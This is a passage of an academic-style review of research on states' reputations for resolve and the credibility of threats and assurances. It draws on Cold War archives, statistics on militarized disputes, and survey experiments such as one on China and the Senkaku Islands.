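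People can take a threat seriously without thinking that the other side is likely to carry it out. Suppose that in 1958 an adviser saw a 30% chance of Soviet retaliation, which would do 10 units of harm. By 1962 he sees only a 15% chance, but Soviet weapons have improved and the harm would be 100 units. The expected harm has risen from 3 to 15, so he will sound much more worried in meetings, although the threat's credibility has halved. Officials seldom wrote down such estimates, so anyone reading their papers has to work out whether they were worried because they thought retaliation was likely or because of the harm it would do.

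The problem is worst in nuclear crises. A review of Press's book, *Calculating Credibility* (2006), says it was hard to see how either nuclear power could make a threat to retaliate believable. If officials thought even a small chance of nuclear war was intolerable, they had little reason to judge Khrushchev's record closely.

### Why leaders worried about their own reputations

Press also noticed that the American and British leaders who paid so little attention to past Soviet behaviour "worried constantly about their own reputation". They seem to have expected Khrushchev to judge them by a standard they did not apply to him. The National Security Archive's *The Berlin Crisis* says that Dwight Eisenhower and Kennedy both believed American credibility was at stake in Berlin, where a failure could disrupt NATO.

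In 1961 the former secretary of state Dean Acheson advised Kennedy on Berlin. The *Report by Dean Acheson* starts from the fact that the United States could devastate the Soviet Union as thoroughly as it could two years earlier. If the American deterrent had become less effective, Acheson reasoned, Khrushchev must have begun to doubt Washington's willingness to use it. Acheson therefore wanted to change Khrushchev's mind, but he thought that simply threatening nuclear war over the access routes would not address this doubt.

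If Press is right about how leaders judge each other, much of this worry was wasted. In his thesis, he advises governments not to fight for the sake of their credibility. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo object that the sceptics, with the partial exception of Tang, can't explain why so many leaders would believe something false about their own work. Leaders sometimes talk about reputation to win public support for a firm policy, but they have also made sacrifices because they believed it mattered. When Cambodia seized the American container ship Mayaguez in 1975, Gerald Ford responded aggressively to show that the United States still had resolve after Vietnam.

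Perhaps judging a rival and protecting a reputation were two different jobs for the leaders. An official judging Khrushchev in the middle of a crisis has to predict what he will do in the next few weeks, and has plenty of fresh information. The same official has to protect a reputation with future disputes in mind, when rivals will know much less. It would be reasonable to concentrate on power and interests in the first job and on the record in the second. That would fit Fearon's argument that a record has most of its effect before a crisis begins.

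Findings also depend on whose papers a researcher reads. Casler (2021) analysed the text of two collections of American national security documents and studied two early Cold War decisions. Concern about credibility affected how hawkish the diplomats' advice was relative to military officers' advice. Casler attributes this to what each organization teaches its members. Frequent concern about reputation in a file may therefore reflect the State Department's habits more than the president's opinion.

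### What Moscow learned from American defeats

The Cold War documents Press used come from Washington and London, so they can't show whether the Americans were right to worry about Soviet opinion. Hopf's *Peripheral Visions* examines the Soviet side. The United States had fought in many parts of the Third World mainly to deter the Soviet Union, and much less for anything it wanted there. If that policy made sense, Soviet leaders should have seen each American defeat as a sign of weakness elsewhere and each American success as a warning.

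Hopf examined Soviet gains in Vietnam, Angola, Ethiopia, Afghanistan, Iran and Nicaragua, and Soviet losses in Ghana in 1966, the Middle East between 1967 and 1980, and Grenada in 1983. According to Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, he found that Soviet leaders inferred nothing from American conduct in these places about what the United States would do in Europe or East Asia.

The individual cases were less uniform. In his chapter titles, Hopf calls Vietnam a crucial case that deterrence theory fails, but the Middle East "a boon for deterrence". In a 1992 book that Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo cite, John Orme argued that Soviet leaders did sometimes conclude from a weak American response that the United States lacked resolve.

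Hopf's result counts against the officials who treated South Vietnam as a test of every American commitment, but much less against Downs and Jones. Soviet leaders could see that the United States valued West Germany far more than South Vietnam, so the fall of Saigon gave them little reason to expect an American retreat in Europe. On Downs and Jones's theory, an effect would be more likely in a conflict of about the same value to the United States, such as the civil war in Angola, which broke out the year Saigon fell.

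### The crises before 1914

In *Reputation and international politics*, Mercer tested deterrence theory against social psychology using three crises before the First World War: the First Moroccan Crisis (1905–1906), the crisis over Bosnia-Herzegovina (1908–1909) and the Agadir crisis (1911). The same great powers confronted each other repeatedly within a few years, so they had ample opportunity to form opinions of one another.

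In 1909, Russia gave way under German pressure and accepted Austria-Hungary's annexation of Bosnia. As Mercer describes it, deterrence theory predicts that everyone would then have thought Russia irresolute and expected it to yield again. His own psychological theory predicts that Germany and Austria-Hungary, which welcomed the retreat, would have attributed it to Russia's situation, while Russia's disappointed partners would have blamed its character. Mercer concluded from his cases that backing down did not make adversaries see a state as weak, and that a reputation for resolve is not worth fighting for. He added that even winning a war might not give a state that reputation among observers determined to think it irresolute.

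Later work complicates both halves of Mercer's pattern. *Militant Islam and the Futile Fight for Reputation* examines how militant Islamists interpreted American and Soviet interventions in Muslim countries from the 1980s onwards. It argues that a state can get a reputation for weakness even among enemies who welcome its retreat, and that standing firm may not improve its reputation with them. This is nearly the reverse of what Mercer found, though the article also advises against fighting for reputation. Gregory Miller's *Shadow of the Past* (2011) re-examined Mercer's three crises with a focus on alliances, and Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo count it among the studies that found reputation mattered there. Perhaps the pre-war powers cared little about an enemy's past retreats and much more about whether a partner had kept its commitments.

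### What crisis papers can miss

The Falklands is the standard counterexample to Press. British retreats over Suez and Rhodesia shaped the expectations of Argentina's foreign minister, Costa Méndez, before the invasion, but were no longer part of the argument after it. The junta had other motives, including distracting the public from troubles at home, but Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo think it probably would not have invaded if it had judged British resolve correctly.

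The Falklands case only partly supports the view that rivals judge a state by its record. Britain had announced in 1981 that it would withdraw HMS Endurance, its patrol ship in the South Atlantic, and the islands were 8,000 miles from London. A supporter of Press could explain Argentine confidence by those facts alone. In addition, the account of Costa Méndez's thinking comes from an essay published in 2003, long after the war, and a minister who has misjudged an opponent has a motive to stress how misleading the opponent's behaviour was. But the case does show that a record can influence leaders who never mention it in a crisis.

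This objection largely disposes of Press's argument that leaders' failure to cite the past shows they ignored it, but it has much less force against his evidence on Berlin. If American officials had taken Khrushchev's retreats into account without saying so, their estimates of Soviet credibility should have fallen, other things being equal, but they rose. A defender of reputation would have to argue that the estimates would have risen even faster if Khrushchev had carried out his first ultimatum. That is quite possible, and the archives can't rule it out, but they suggest that Khrushchev's record, if it mattered, mattered less than the other changes of those years.

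Marquez reports Press saying that power and interests determine credibility "at least during crises". With that limit, Press and his critics disagree less than they seem to. But his advice not to fight for a reputation is sound only if a bad record doesn't encourage rivals to start crises. Documents written during crises are poor evidence on that question, so Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo turned to statistics on how disputes begin.

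### How reviewers received Press

Many readers found Press persuasive. Ralph Hitchens, in *The Journal of Military History*, thought Press's *Calculating Credibility* should be required reading for historians and policy experts, and *Choice* called it well researched and controversial. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo report that even some game theorists came to accept his findings, although their models predicted that past actions would matter.

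In *Fighting for Credibility*, Harvey and Mitton (2016) object that Press, Mercer and Hopf relied on a handful of cases from the early twentieth century and the Cold War, which are a weak basis for advice about how a small state will react to a threat from the United States today. Like Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, they think separating the two theories is artificial.

Harvey and Mitton's main example is Syria in 2013. After the August sarin attack, Obama sent warships and asked Congress to authorize air strikes, and a Senate committee voted in favour. Bashar al-Assad then agreed to give up Syria's chemical weapons. Harvey and Mitton argue that American conduct in Iraq between 1991 and 2003 had made the threat believable. But they also report that the United States had failed to respond to 11 earlier chemical attacks by the Syrian military. If Assad was judging Obama by his recent record, he had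 good reason to ignore the threat. Press could fairly cite the case as evidence that leaders judge threats by present power and interests, since Assad gave way when the ships were in place and the committee had voted.

### Khrushchev's opinion of two presidents

The best archival evidence for reputation comes from Danielle Lupton's study of the Berlin and Cuban crises from the Soviet side. In *Leaders, Perceptions, and Reputations for Resolve*, Lupton (2014) used process tracing, which here means following one decision maker's judgements step by step as events unfolded. Lupton concluded that leaders acquire reputations separate from those of their states, that their early words and actions count most, and that opinions of them are hard to change once formed.

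Eisenhower's reputation with Khrushchev took time to settle. According to *A Reputation for Resolute Action*, a chapter of Lupton's later book, Eisenhower's early statements led Khrushchev to expect certain behaviour from him. But Khrushchev learned little about the president at the 1955 Geneva summit, because he thought the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, was in charge of the negotiations. In the year before his 1958 ultimatum, Khrushchev changed his mind about who controlled American policy. In Lupton's account, he retreated from the ultimatum once he decided that Eisenhower wouldn't give way first.

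Kennedy had talked tough as a candidate, but in April 1961 he held back when a CIA-backed invasion by Cuban exiles failed at the Bay of Pigs. Khrushchev concluded that Kennedy was irresolute, and changed his mind only after Kennedy had responded firmly several times.

Lupton and Press could both be right, because they studied opposite sides of the same confrontation. Western officials may have judged Khrushchev mainly by his power and interests, while he judged Kennedy partly by the Bay of Pigs. In that case Kennedy was right to worry about his reputation, even though his own government gave little weight to Khrushchev's.

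Debs, Blankenship and colleagues (2023), in *Roundtable Review 14-12*, praise Lupton's evidence but question how much it proves. Kathleen Powers, one of the reviewers, suggests that Khrushchev may have noticed whatever fitted his existing beliefs. He stressed Eisenhower's resolve over Taiwan and seems to have ignored Eisenhower's lack of firmness over Iraq. Powers also points out that leaders can cite an opponent's resolve afterwards to justify a decision they made for other reasons, so the cases can't establish that American firmness caused Khrushchev's retreats. Brian Blankenship adds that nobody can know what Khrushchev would have thought of Kennedy after the Bay of Pigs if Kennedy hadn't talked tough beforehand.

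All of these judgements concern resolve, but the Cuban crisis ended with Kennedy promising not to invade Cuba in return for Khrushchev removing the missiles. Kennedy's government had backed the Bay of Pigs invasion 18 months earlier. That may have made him look weak, but it was also a good reason to doubt that he would leave Cuba alone. Press studied how Americans judged Soviet threats, and Lupton studied how Khrushchev judged American resolve, so neither examined why Khrushchev thought the promise was worth having.

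## What statistics on disputes show

Statistical studies compare the years when one state challenged another with the many years when it didn't, so unlike crisis papers, they can include governments that considered a challenge but decided against it. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo used this approach to test whether states that back down face more challenges afterwards.

### Turning a record into a number

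The study's main source was a dataset of 2,332 known militarized disputes between states from 1816 to 2001, ranging from threats of force and border violations to wars. The study has two observations per year for each pair of states, one for each state's conduct towards the other. For 1965, for example, India's conduct towards Pakistan is one observation and Pakistan's conduct towards India is another.

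It matters who starts a dispute, because a state that has just backed down may pick a fight to repair its image. Clare and Danilovic (2010), in *Multiple Audiences and Reputation Building in International Conflicts*, found this behaviour at least among long-standing rivals. In a simple count of disputes, such fights would look like rivals exploiting a bad reputation, so Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo counted only the challenges that other states started.

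In their coding, a state got a "bad reputation" by yielding in a dispute without using force. The score was 1 in the year after the retreat and fell by 0.1 each year, so a state that yielded in 1950 would score 1 in 1951, 0.5 in 1956 and 0 from 1961 on. They assumed this rate, though they also tried others. A state got a "good reputation" by fighting and winning. Their main measures ignored outcomes that observers could read either way. Egypt, for example, lost the Yom Kippur War of 1973, but its decision to fight a stronger opponent made it look resolute.

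States that yield differ from other states in many ways, so the study controlled for the two states' capabilities, how democratic they were, whether they were allies or neighbours, and whether either was a major power. The most important control was the number of disputes the target had been in over the previous ten years. A state that is often in disputes has more chances to yield, and it will also face more challenges whatever its reputation.

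### Retreats and later challenges

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that a state that had yielded the year before was more than two and a half times as likely to face a challenge as one that hadn't yielded for ten years. When they controlled for past disputes, it was still more than twice as likely. The result also held when they used a different crisis dataset to identify retreats, and when they compared each pair of states only with itself at other times.

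These are multiples of a small risk, because most pairs of states have no dispute in most years. If a rival had a 1 in 1,000 chance of challenging a state in a given year, doubling that risk would make it 2 in 1,000. The effect was slightly larger than the difference between a pair that includes a full autocracy and a pair of full democracies. It was smaller than the effects of many of the variables that Press's side of the debate emphasizes, such as relative power, and much smaller than the effect of being neighbours.

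Winning seemed to deter challenges. A state with no victory in the past ten years was 50% more likely to face one than a state that had won a fight the year before. This result is more fragile, because it disappears without the control for past disputes. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo expected that, since states that win fights also tend to be in a lot of them. Mercer's theory is compatible with a benefit from winning, but not with harm from retreating.

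When the analysis excluded the state that had won the original concession, the increase in risk fell from over 100% to about 60%. Countries that had only observed the concession also seemed to draw a lesson from it, but a weaker one.

The subject of the dispute made a much bigger difference. A state that had yielded over territory the year before was more than fifteen times as likely to face a new territorial challenge as one that hadn't done so for ten years. Yielding over other matters had a far smaller effect on territorial challenges, one that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The pattern was similar for disputes about who should govern a country but did not hold for disputes over policy, perhaps because the policy category covers too many different kinds of quarrel.

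The extra risk was statistically indistinguishable whether the leader who had backed down was still in power or had been replaced. Lupton's *Reexamining Reputation for Resolve* (2018), summarized on Women Also Know Stuff's *Danielle Lupton* page, finds a larger role for leaders. Lupton measured how long a target went before the same foreign leader started another dispute with it. Leaders who had responded to provocation with more violence or severity had longer periods of peace. Lupton found some similar effects for states, but less consistently, and warned that the way scholars measure resolve can change the results.

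*Reputation and Status as Motives for War* (Dafoe, Renshon and Huth, 2014) offers one way to reconcile the two results. It conjectures that a reputation attaches to whoever most influences the behaviour in question. Reputation should therefore attach to the leader more strongly in an autocracy than in a democracy, and more strongly under a president than under a parliamentary government. If so, an average over all states since 1816 probably understates how much a new American president changes what rivals expect.

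### Weakness as a rival explanation

A state might yield because it is weak, and then face another challenge because it is still weak. The study controlled for capabilities with an index of population, economic output and military strength. Such an index would miss a demoralized army or a government about to fall, both of which a neighbour might notice. Comparing the same pair of states over time removes the effect of their lasting differences, but not of weakness that lasts only a few years.

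Suppose, for illustration, that temporarily weak states have a 4% chance of facing a challenge each year and other states a 1% chance. Suppose also that half of the states that yielded last year are weak, compared with a tenth of those that did not. The states that yielded then have a 2.5% chance of facing a challenge, and the others a 1.3% chance. Yielding appears to almost double the risk, even though no challenger considered any state's record.

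The results on territory make it harder to attribute all the challenges to weakness. A weak state should attract challenges of every kind, so yielding over other matters should predict territorial challenges nearly as well as yielding over land does. But the territorial figure may also reflect the tendency of contested borders to stay contested. A neighbour that takes one valley and then demands the next may have wanted both from the start, without having learned anything about the other state's character. I would therefore treat the fifteenfold figure as good evidence that disputes recur over the same subject, but weaker evidence about reputation.

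### The exchange over American threats

A study of American threats seemed to support the opposite conclusion. In *It is Time to Drive a Stake into the Heart of the American Credibility Myth*, Pfundstein Chamberlain (2016) examined compellent threats in every international crisis from 1945 to 2007 that involved the United States. A compellent threat demands that a state change what it is already doing, while a deterrent threat warns it not to start.

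She found that whenever a target refused an explicit demand of this kind, the United States carried out its threat. Targets gave in to 55% of these threats during the Cold War but only 25% afterwards. If carrying out threats made later ones more effective, the rate should have risen as the record grew. Using force against a country didn't make it more compliant either. Iraq resisted weapons inspections after losing the 1991 Gulf War, and Muammar Qaddafi defied Obama's threat in 2011 even though the United States had bombed Libya in 1986.

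Because the record contains no bluffs, the study can't compare what happened after a bluff with what happened after a kept threat. The fall from 55% to 25% shows that following through isn't enough to make threats work, but it doesn't show that a bluff would have done no harm. Other things also changed around 1990: the Soviet Union collapsed, American threats became more frequent, and complying with some of the later demands would have removed a ruler from power.

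Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2016), in *What American Credibility Myth?*, replied that a state's record matters more for whether a crisis starts than for who wins it, which is Fearon's point about selection. They added that challengers adjust their demands. A rival may demand more from a state it thinks irresolute, and the state may then refuse, so a state with a bad reputation won't necessarily back down repeatedly. Beardsley and Wilkenfeld (2024) note that scholars still know little about how a defender's visible characteristics affect what a challenger learns from the defender's actions during a crisis.

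Both sides cited Saddam Hussein's decision to resist in 2003. Pfundstein Chamberlain pointed out that Saddam expected the Americans to attack, so their threat failed even though it was credible. Saddam doubted that they would accept the losses involved in overthrowing him. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo replied that this doubt came from the American record. Saddam said he had seen the United States leave Lebanon after losing marines there in 1983. The decision not to march on Baghdad in 1991, the withdrawal from Somalia and the reluctance to risk casualties over Kosovo had strengthened his view.

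*Doubling Down on Reputation* (War on the Rocks, 2016), Pfundstein Chamberlain's rejoinder, separates three things people call resolve: willingness to start military action, to bear its costs, and to inflict violence. The United States had a strong record of starting military action and a much weaker one of accepting casualties. Her book *Cheap Threats* (2016) argues that part of the problem is how easily the United States can carry out its threats, because a low-cost air strike is little evidence of what else Washington would endure.

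She also objected that Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo had not measured reputation. They define it as what others believe about a state's willingness to risk war, but their data record who won and who yielded. In her view, they had shown only that states good at winning disputes get into fewer of them.

She is right about what they measured. No dataset records what every government thought of every other for two centuries, so a study on this scale has to infer beliefs from behaviour. But her alternative still needs a reason why challengers would choose states that tend to lose. The challengers might be reacting to past retreats or to present weakness, and the data can't fully separate the two.

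The two studies' main findings are compatible. Carrying out a threat may do little to help the next one succeed, while giving in may still invite new challenges. Pfundstein Chamberlain accepts that nobody would take American demands seriously if the United States never followed through. She argues against the narrower claim that it must act in one country to be effective in another.

### Earlier studies of resolve, violence and honesty

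From the late 1980s, Huth and his co-authors repeatedly found that a state that was conciliatory in one crisis fared worse in later dealings with the same opponent. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo point out that reputation was relatively likely to matter in these cases, because the actors, and often the issues, were the same each time. Huth studied long-running rivalries and extended deterrence, in which a state (usually a great power) tries to protect another country from attack. His teams also found that a state that had bullied its opponent in an earlier crisis fared worse later, which is odd if everyone respects a willingness to fight.

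Joseph Grieco's 2001 results were also mixed. States that had failed to use force in a crisis were more likely to face another challenge from the same opponent, but states that had been defeated were less likely to.

Vesna Danilovic reached a conclusion closer to Press's in a 2002 book, which found that a great power's interests in a dispute predicted the success of extended deterrence better than its reputation did. Clare and Danilovic's *Reputation for resolve, interests, and conflict* (2012) tested interests and reputation together on deterrence crises from 1895 to 1985. Reputation mattered, but its effect was indirect at best and depended on the state's interests. Because these crises were already under way, reputation could still have a larger effect on whether crises begin.

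Mark Crescenzi studied reputations for violence, which differ from reputations for resolve because a state that readily attacks others may frighten its neighbours into arming or striking first. He and Andrew Enterline had earlier found that a history of violence between two states strongly predicts further disputes between them. Such evidence shows that the past matters, but not that fighting makes a state safer.

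The work most relevant to promises is on honesty. Sartori's *The Might of the Pen* (2002) asks why states believe each other's diplomatic statements, when any state could claim to be ready for war every time with almost no effort. In Sartori's model, states meet repeatedly and care about some disputes much more than others. If a state is caught bluffing, others believe it less for a while, and it is less likely to get what it wants. States therefore have a reason to admit that they won't fight over something minor, so that others will believe them when the matter is serious.

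On this theory, conceding can be honest. Suppose one government gives up a disputed island at once, while another swears to defend its island and then gives it up without a fight. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo would code both as having the same bad reputation because both yielded, but only the second has damaged its reputation for honesty. The distinction could affect many cases, since Dafoe and colleagues cite a count by Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser that found coercive threats in fewer than 17% of the disputes in either of the two main datasets. Most of the disputes therefore provide no direct evidence of what happens when a state fails to carry out such a threat.

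### Newer work

Joshua Schwartz's *Dovish Reputation Theory* (2022) combined data on militarized disputes with party manifestos, survey experiments and case studies. Schwartz agrees with Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo that backing down hurts a state's reputation for resolve, other things being equal. But fighting can hurt it too, if the public grows tired of war and foreign governments notice. That damage can equal or exceed the benefit of standing firm.

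According to the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *Reluctance to Back Down Is No Reason to Fight* (2026), Schwartz expects such a backlash when the aim is regime change, when few direct security interests are at stake, when the costs are high, or when the war ends in defeat. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's main measure of a good reputation covers only victories, so it can't show whether a state gains anything by fighting a costly war and losing. On Schwartz's account, the Vietnam War may have weakened the reputation that American officials fought it to protect.

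*Replication Data for: Conflict Management as an Insular Strategy?* (2025) covers disputes between pairs of countries over land, rivers and maritime areas, and their attempts to settle them. The accompanying theory is that two countries can learn from earlier attempts on the same subject but are less likely to apply those lessons to a different one, partly because each subject has its own specialists, and the people who negotiate over a river may know little about earlier fishing talks.

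### From disputes to promises

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo leave open whether their findings extend to honesty and reliability. If they do, a state that breaks an agreement should lose more trust with the other party than with countries that only watched. The damage should also be greatest for agreements on subjects similar to that of the broken one, as Downs and Jones predicted.

*International Reputation with Changing Resolve* (Sartori, 2016) offers an explanation for both patterns, using a model in which a state's resolve carries over only partly from one dispute to the next. If resolve changes too much, a rival learns nothing useful from the past, which is why similar disputes are more informative. A challenger that expects to face the same state again also gains more from learning how resolute that state is, so it is more willing to test it, even at some loss to itself. The equivalent for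 promises might be a small agreement that lets a rival see whether a state keeps its word before risking anything larger.

But distrust of a promise may not show up in these datasets. A government that no longer believes another state's assurances can refuse to sign the next agreement, or quietly build the weapons that the agreement would have limited, without threatening that state or sending troops to the border.

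## What experiments show about threats and assurances

Researchers can test whether people believe a promise with a survey experiment, in which respondents read a short account of a dispute and estimate what one of the states will do. The researchers write several versions of the account that differ only in one detail, such as whether the state backed down last time, and give each respondent one version at random. With enough respondents, the groups reading each version are much alike, so a clear difference in their answers must come from that detail.

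Experiments can isolate the effect of a state's record in a way that archives and dispute data can't. An experiment can give a state that backed down and a state that stood firm exactly the same army, so military weakness can't explain why respondents judge them differently. The record can also affect respondents' estimates without their mentioning it, which avoids the problem Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found in crisis documents. The drawback is that most respondents are ordinary people reading about an invented crisis.

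### Whether a reputation belongs to the leader or the state

Renshon, Dafoe and Huth, in *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*, tested their earlier conjecture that a reputation attaches to whoever has the most influence over the behaviour in question. In August 2014, 1,804 Americans on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, read about a territorial dispute between Country A and Country B. Four details varied:

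- whether A had stood firm or backed down in its last two disputes with B
- whether A's current leader had been in charge at the time
- whether that leader had "complete" or "very little" control over foreign policy
- whether A was stronger than B, weaker, or about equal

Respondents who read that A had backed down before put the chance that it would stand firm now at 35% on average, while those who read that it had stood firm put it at 80%. The 45-point gap was about the same whether A was stronger, weaker or equal. Under the strict form of current calculus theory, there should have been almost no gap.

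A supporter of Press could still reply that respondents may have inferred from the record that A cared a lot about its quarrel with B, which is a judgment about A's interests. The experiment didn't vary how much A cared about the territory, and both earlier disputes were with the same opponent. It shows that the record changed people's forecasts, but it doesn't show what they inferred from the record.

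When the leader had complete control over foreign policy, A's record moved estimates by 51 points if the same leader was still in office and by 28 points if a new one had taken over, so a little more than half of the effect remained after a change of leader. The extra effect of having the same leader was 24 points for leaders with complete control and 16 points for those with very little. That difference of 8 points supports the conjecture, but its margin of error was 6 points. Even leaders with almost no say over foreign policy acquired a personal reputation.

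The worked example of a treaty exit assumed that half of the lost trust would carry over to a new government. The results for Country A make that assumption look reasonable, at least for resolve. The results are less consistent with the dispute data, in which the risk of a new challenge was about the same whether or not the leader had changed.

In February 2015, Renshon and colleagues ran a more realistic version based on a Brookings Institution war game. In the scenario, Iran had walked out of nuclear talks after a bombing at one of its nuclear facilities, terrorists it backed had killed American tourists and scientists, and the United States had blockaded the Strait of Hormuz. Respondents put the chance that Iran would stand firm at 32% if it had backed down before and 66% if it hadn't. Having the same leader added 11 points to the effect for a powerful leader and 5 for a weak one, much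 less than in the abstract version.

In the Iran version, the estimated effect of Iran's record was 38 points under a new leader but only 34 points overall, averaging across new and continuing leaders. Since the effect was supposedly larger under a continuing leader, the average should have been above 38. The safer conclusion is that most of the effect survived a change of leader.

In Lupton's experiments, the individual leader matters more. One experiment followed a leader through repeated encounters. According to Debs and colleagues, the leader's words and actions both affected how resolute respondents thought the leader was, and tough talk followed by weak behaviour damaged that impression. As with Khrushchev, early words mattered most, and first impressions influenced later ones.

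Lupton's other experiment introduced a new leader, whom respondents judged largely by that leader's own conduct, whatever the predecessor's reputation. Renshon and colleagues told respondents nothing about what the new leader had done, so respondents had to rely on the country's record. The results are compatible if a new leader inherits much of the country's reputation at first and then begins to replace it. Jennifer Spindel, a reviewer in the roundtable, asks whether this process might start before a leader takes office. For example, Joe Biden had spent decades in Congress before becoming president, so his first statements as president may have revealed less than Kennedy's did.

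### How the record compares with other cues

Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo tested many cues together in *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?* (2019). They used a conjoint experiment, which describes each country by a list of randomly drawn features. Researchers can then estimate how much each feature matters when respondents also see the others. This is closer to what a government faces than a story with one conspicuous detail.

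They found that ordinary Americans are "intuitive deterrence theorists" who rely heavily on capabilities, stakes, signals and past actions. The results give some support to both sides of the dispute. Respondents used power and interests, as Press would expect, but they also used the record when they had information about power and interests. They thought democracies less resolute than autocracies, although a well-known theory holds that democracies make more credible threats because voters can punish a leader who backs down.

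*How Contextual Factors Influence Leader-Specific Reputations*, a chapter of Lupton's book, compares how different cues about a new leader's state affect judgments of the leader's resolve. Only the state's reputation and its interest in the issue consistently affected how resolute respondents thought the leader was. This result fits poorly with either theory in its strict form, because the record and interests both mattered, while military power had no consistent effect.

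Rankings like this depend partly on how the researchers describe each cue. Two retreats in a row are more vivid than "slightly inferior" forces, and power might have mattered more if the story had given one state ten times as many aircraft as its opponent. Comparing how the same cue affects different judgements within one experiment is safer, and an experiment on assurances makes this possible.

### Power and the promise not to ask for more

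Cebul and colleagues apply Schelling's point about assurances to a state facing a demand. If the state expects further demands whether or not it complies, it may as well resist and keep what it has.

Power strengthens the challenger's threat but weakens its assurance, so more power could make the target more or less likely to give in, depending on which effect is larger. Scholars may have overlooked this during the Cold War because nuclear deterrence made the superpowers' assurances seem credible without much effort.

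A record of restraint could help in two ways. It may show that the challenger's aims are limited. It may also give the challenger something to lose, because a state that exploits one concession will find it harder to obtain the next. This second effect could occur even if everyone already knows what the challenger wants, provided that it values its reputation enough. Bismarck, for example, took no territory from Austria after defeating it, then spent years building treaties to convince Germany's neighbours that it wanted nothing further. That helped delay an alliance between France and Russia for several decades. By contrast, Muammar Qaddafi sought and received American assurances about regime change before giving up his nuclear programme in 2003, but the United States intervened against him in 2011.

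The experiment, conducted in March 2018, used a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans. Respondents advised the US government in an imaginary crisis set in 2025. China demanded that the United States recognize its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. The Chinese leader promised peaceful relations if Washington agreed and threatened "active measures" if it refused. In the scenario, American experts took this threat to mean provocations against US forces in the East China Sea.

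The story varied which country was militarily superior in the region and how China had treated an earlier agreement. All respondents read that China and Vietnam had agreed in 2020 to divide the Paracel Islands. Some then read that China had kept to the deal for five years, and others that it had recently pressed Vietnam for more. Respondents estimated how likely China was to challenge US forces if Washington refused, and how likely it was to do so even if Washington agreed. They also said how firmly the United States should resist.

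| What respondents judged | Effect of Chinese superiority | Effect of a record of restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility of China's threat (5-point scale) | +0.45 | −0.07 (not significant) |
| Credibility of China's assurance (5-point scale) | −0.21 | +0.35 |
| How firmly the US should resist (4-point scale) | −0.20 | −0.25 |

Respondents gave more weight to China's power when judging its threat, and to its record when judging its assurance. China's treatment of Vietnam made no clear difference to whether they believed the threat, so a state could apparently build a record of restraint without looking weak. Records may still matter for threats, since respondents weren't told whether China had carried out earlier ones.

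The estimates suggest that respondents trusted a superior China that had kept its deal slightly more than an inferior China that had not, so the record more than offset the harm that power did to the assurance. There was no sign that a record of restraint worked less well for a stronger state, which matters for any state that expects to become much stronger, including one with a lead in AI. But superiority in the experiment meant a regional military advantage over a nuclear-armed opponent. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what people would believe if one state became too strong for anyone to resist.

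The effects were modest. Without adjusting for respondents' backgrounds, a record of restraint raised the assurance's average credibility from about 1.7 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 4, or from mild disbelief to roughly even odds that China would leave US forces alone. China's record explained less than 2% of the variation in respondents' answers.

Respondents were about 13% less willing to resist a China with a record of restraint. They were also less willing to resist a superior China, because superiority strengthened its threat more than it weakened its assurance. Cebul and colleagues point out that this balance may not hold elsewhere. The typical respondent thought China about as likely as not to carry out its threat, so greater power could still make the threat much more believable. If a target is already nearly certain that a threat is real, extra power can add little to the threat but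 can still weaken the assurance. The United States has often faced such targets since 1991.

### Making a promise costly to break

A state can also try to make a promise believable by making it harder to break, for example by giving it in public. One reason this might work is that voters may turn against a leader who breaks it. Political scientists use the term "audience cost" for the political damage a leader suffers at home for going back on a public commitment. They first developed the idea for threats, but it may also apply to assurances. *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* argues that if the public dislikes inconsistency, it should punish a leader who promises to stay out of a conflict and then joins it, just as it punishes one who threatens to fight and then doesn't.

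The evidence for this is mixed. The experiment in that article found that Americans disapproved more of a president who had promised to stay out and then went in. But Takei and Paolino repeated the experiment, in a study published in 2023, and didn't find the effect. They suggested that the public's reaction may depend on the time and the circumstances. A leader who relies on public opinion to guarantee a promise may therefore not have that guarantee in ten years.

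Even a real audience cost won't convince a rival that doesn't know about it. Kennedy announced the blockade of Cuba on television, which should have made it politically harder for him to retreat, but historians have found little sign that Khrushchev took American domestic politics seriously. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026) tested whether people in a threatened country notice such costs. In an October 2025 experiment, 1,404 Americans read that Country A objected to a US military base in a neighbouring country. Country A's leader threatened to remove the base by force in some versions and made no threat in others. Country A did not attack in any version.

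The share of respondents who thought Country A's public would approve of its leader was 28.6 percentage points lower when the leader had made an empty threat than when the leader had made no threat. The drop was about the same for a dictatorship (30.0 points) as for a democracy (27.1). Before they learned how the crisis ended, respondents were also more likely to expect an attack if the leader had made a threat. That difference was more than 20 points and varied little between the two kinds of government.

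So Americans, at least, can see that a foreign leader would face public anger at home for backing down, and they don't think this happens only in democracies. But Takei and colleagues tested an empty threat, so their results don't show that a rival would expect equal anger over a broken promise of restraint. The public might even welcome the broken promise if it brought the country an advantage.

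Takei also studied the damage a state suffers abroad when it breaks a commitment. In the version of Cebul and colleagues' story where China broke its deal, it had also bullied Vietnam, so respondents may have been reacting more to the bullying than to the broken promise. To separate the two, Takei had 1,515 American adults read in May 2024 that either China or Japan would announce a massive military build-up in the 2030s. Half of them also read that the build-up departed from the country's earlier commitment, meaning China's "peaceful rise" or Japan's military restraint since 1945. For each country, the build-up was the same whether or not respondents read about the commitment.

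Learning about the earlier commitment China had broken lowered the share of respondents who would believe its future commitments by 18 percentage points. For Japan the drop was 5 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance. On a finer four-point scale, credibility fell clearly for both countries, by 0.40 for China and 0.16 for Japan. So a broken promise can hurt a state's credibility even when its behaviour is otherwise the same, and can hurt a rival more than an ally.

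The difference between China and Japan resembles the pattern Mercer's theory suggests. Americans had reason to dislike a Chinese build-up and to welcome a Japanese one, and they judged China more harshly than Japan for breaking its commitment. If rivals react to the United States in the same way, a broken American promise would do the most damage with the governments that most need reassuring.
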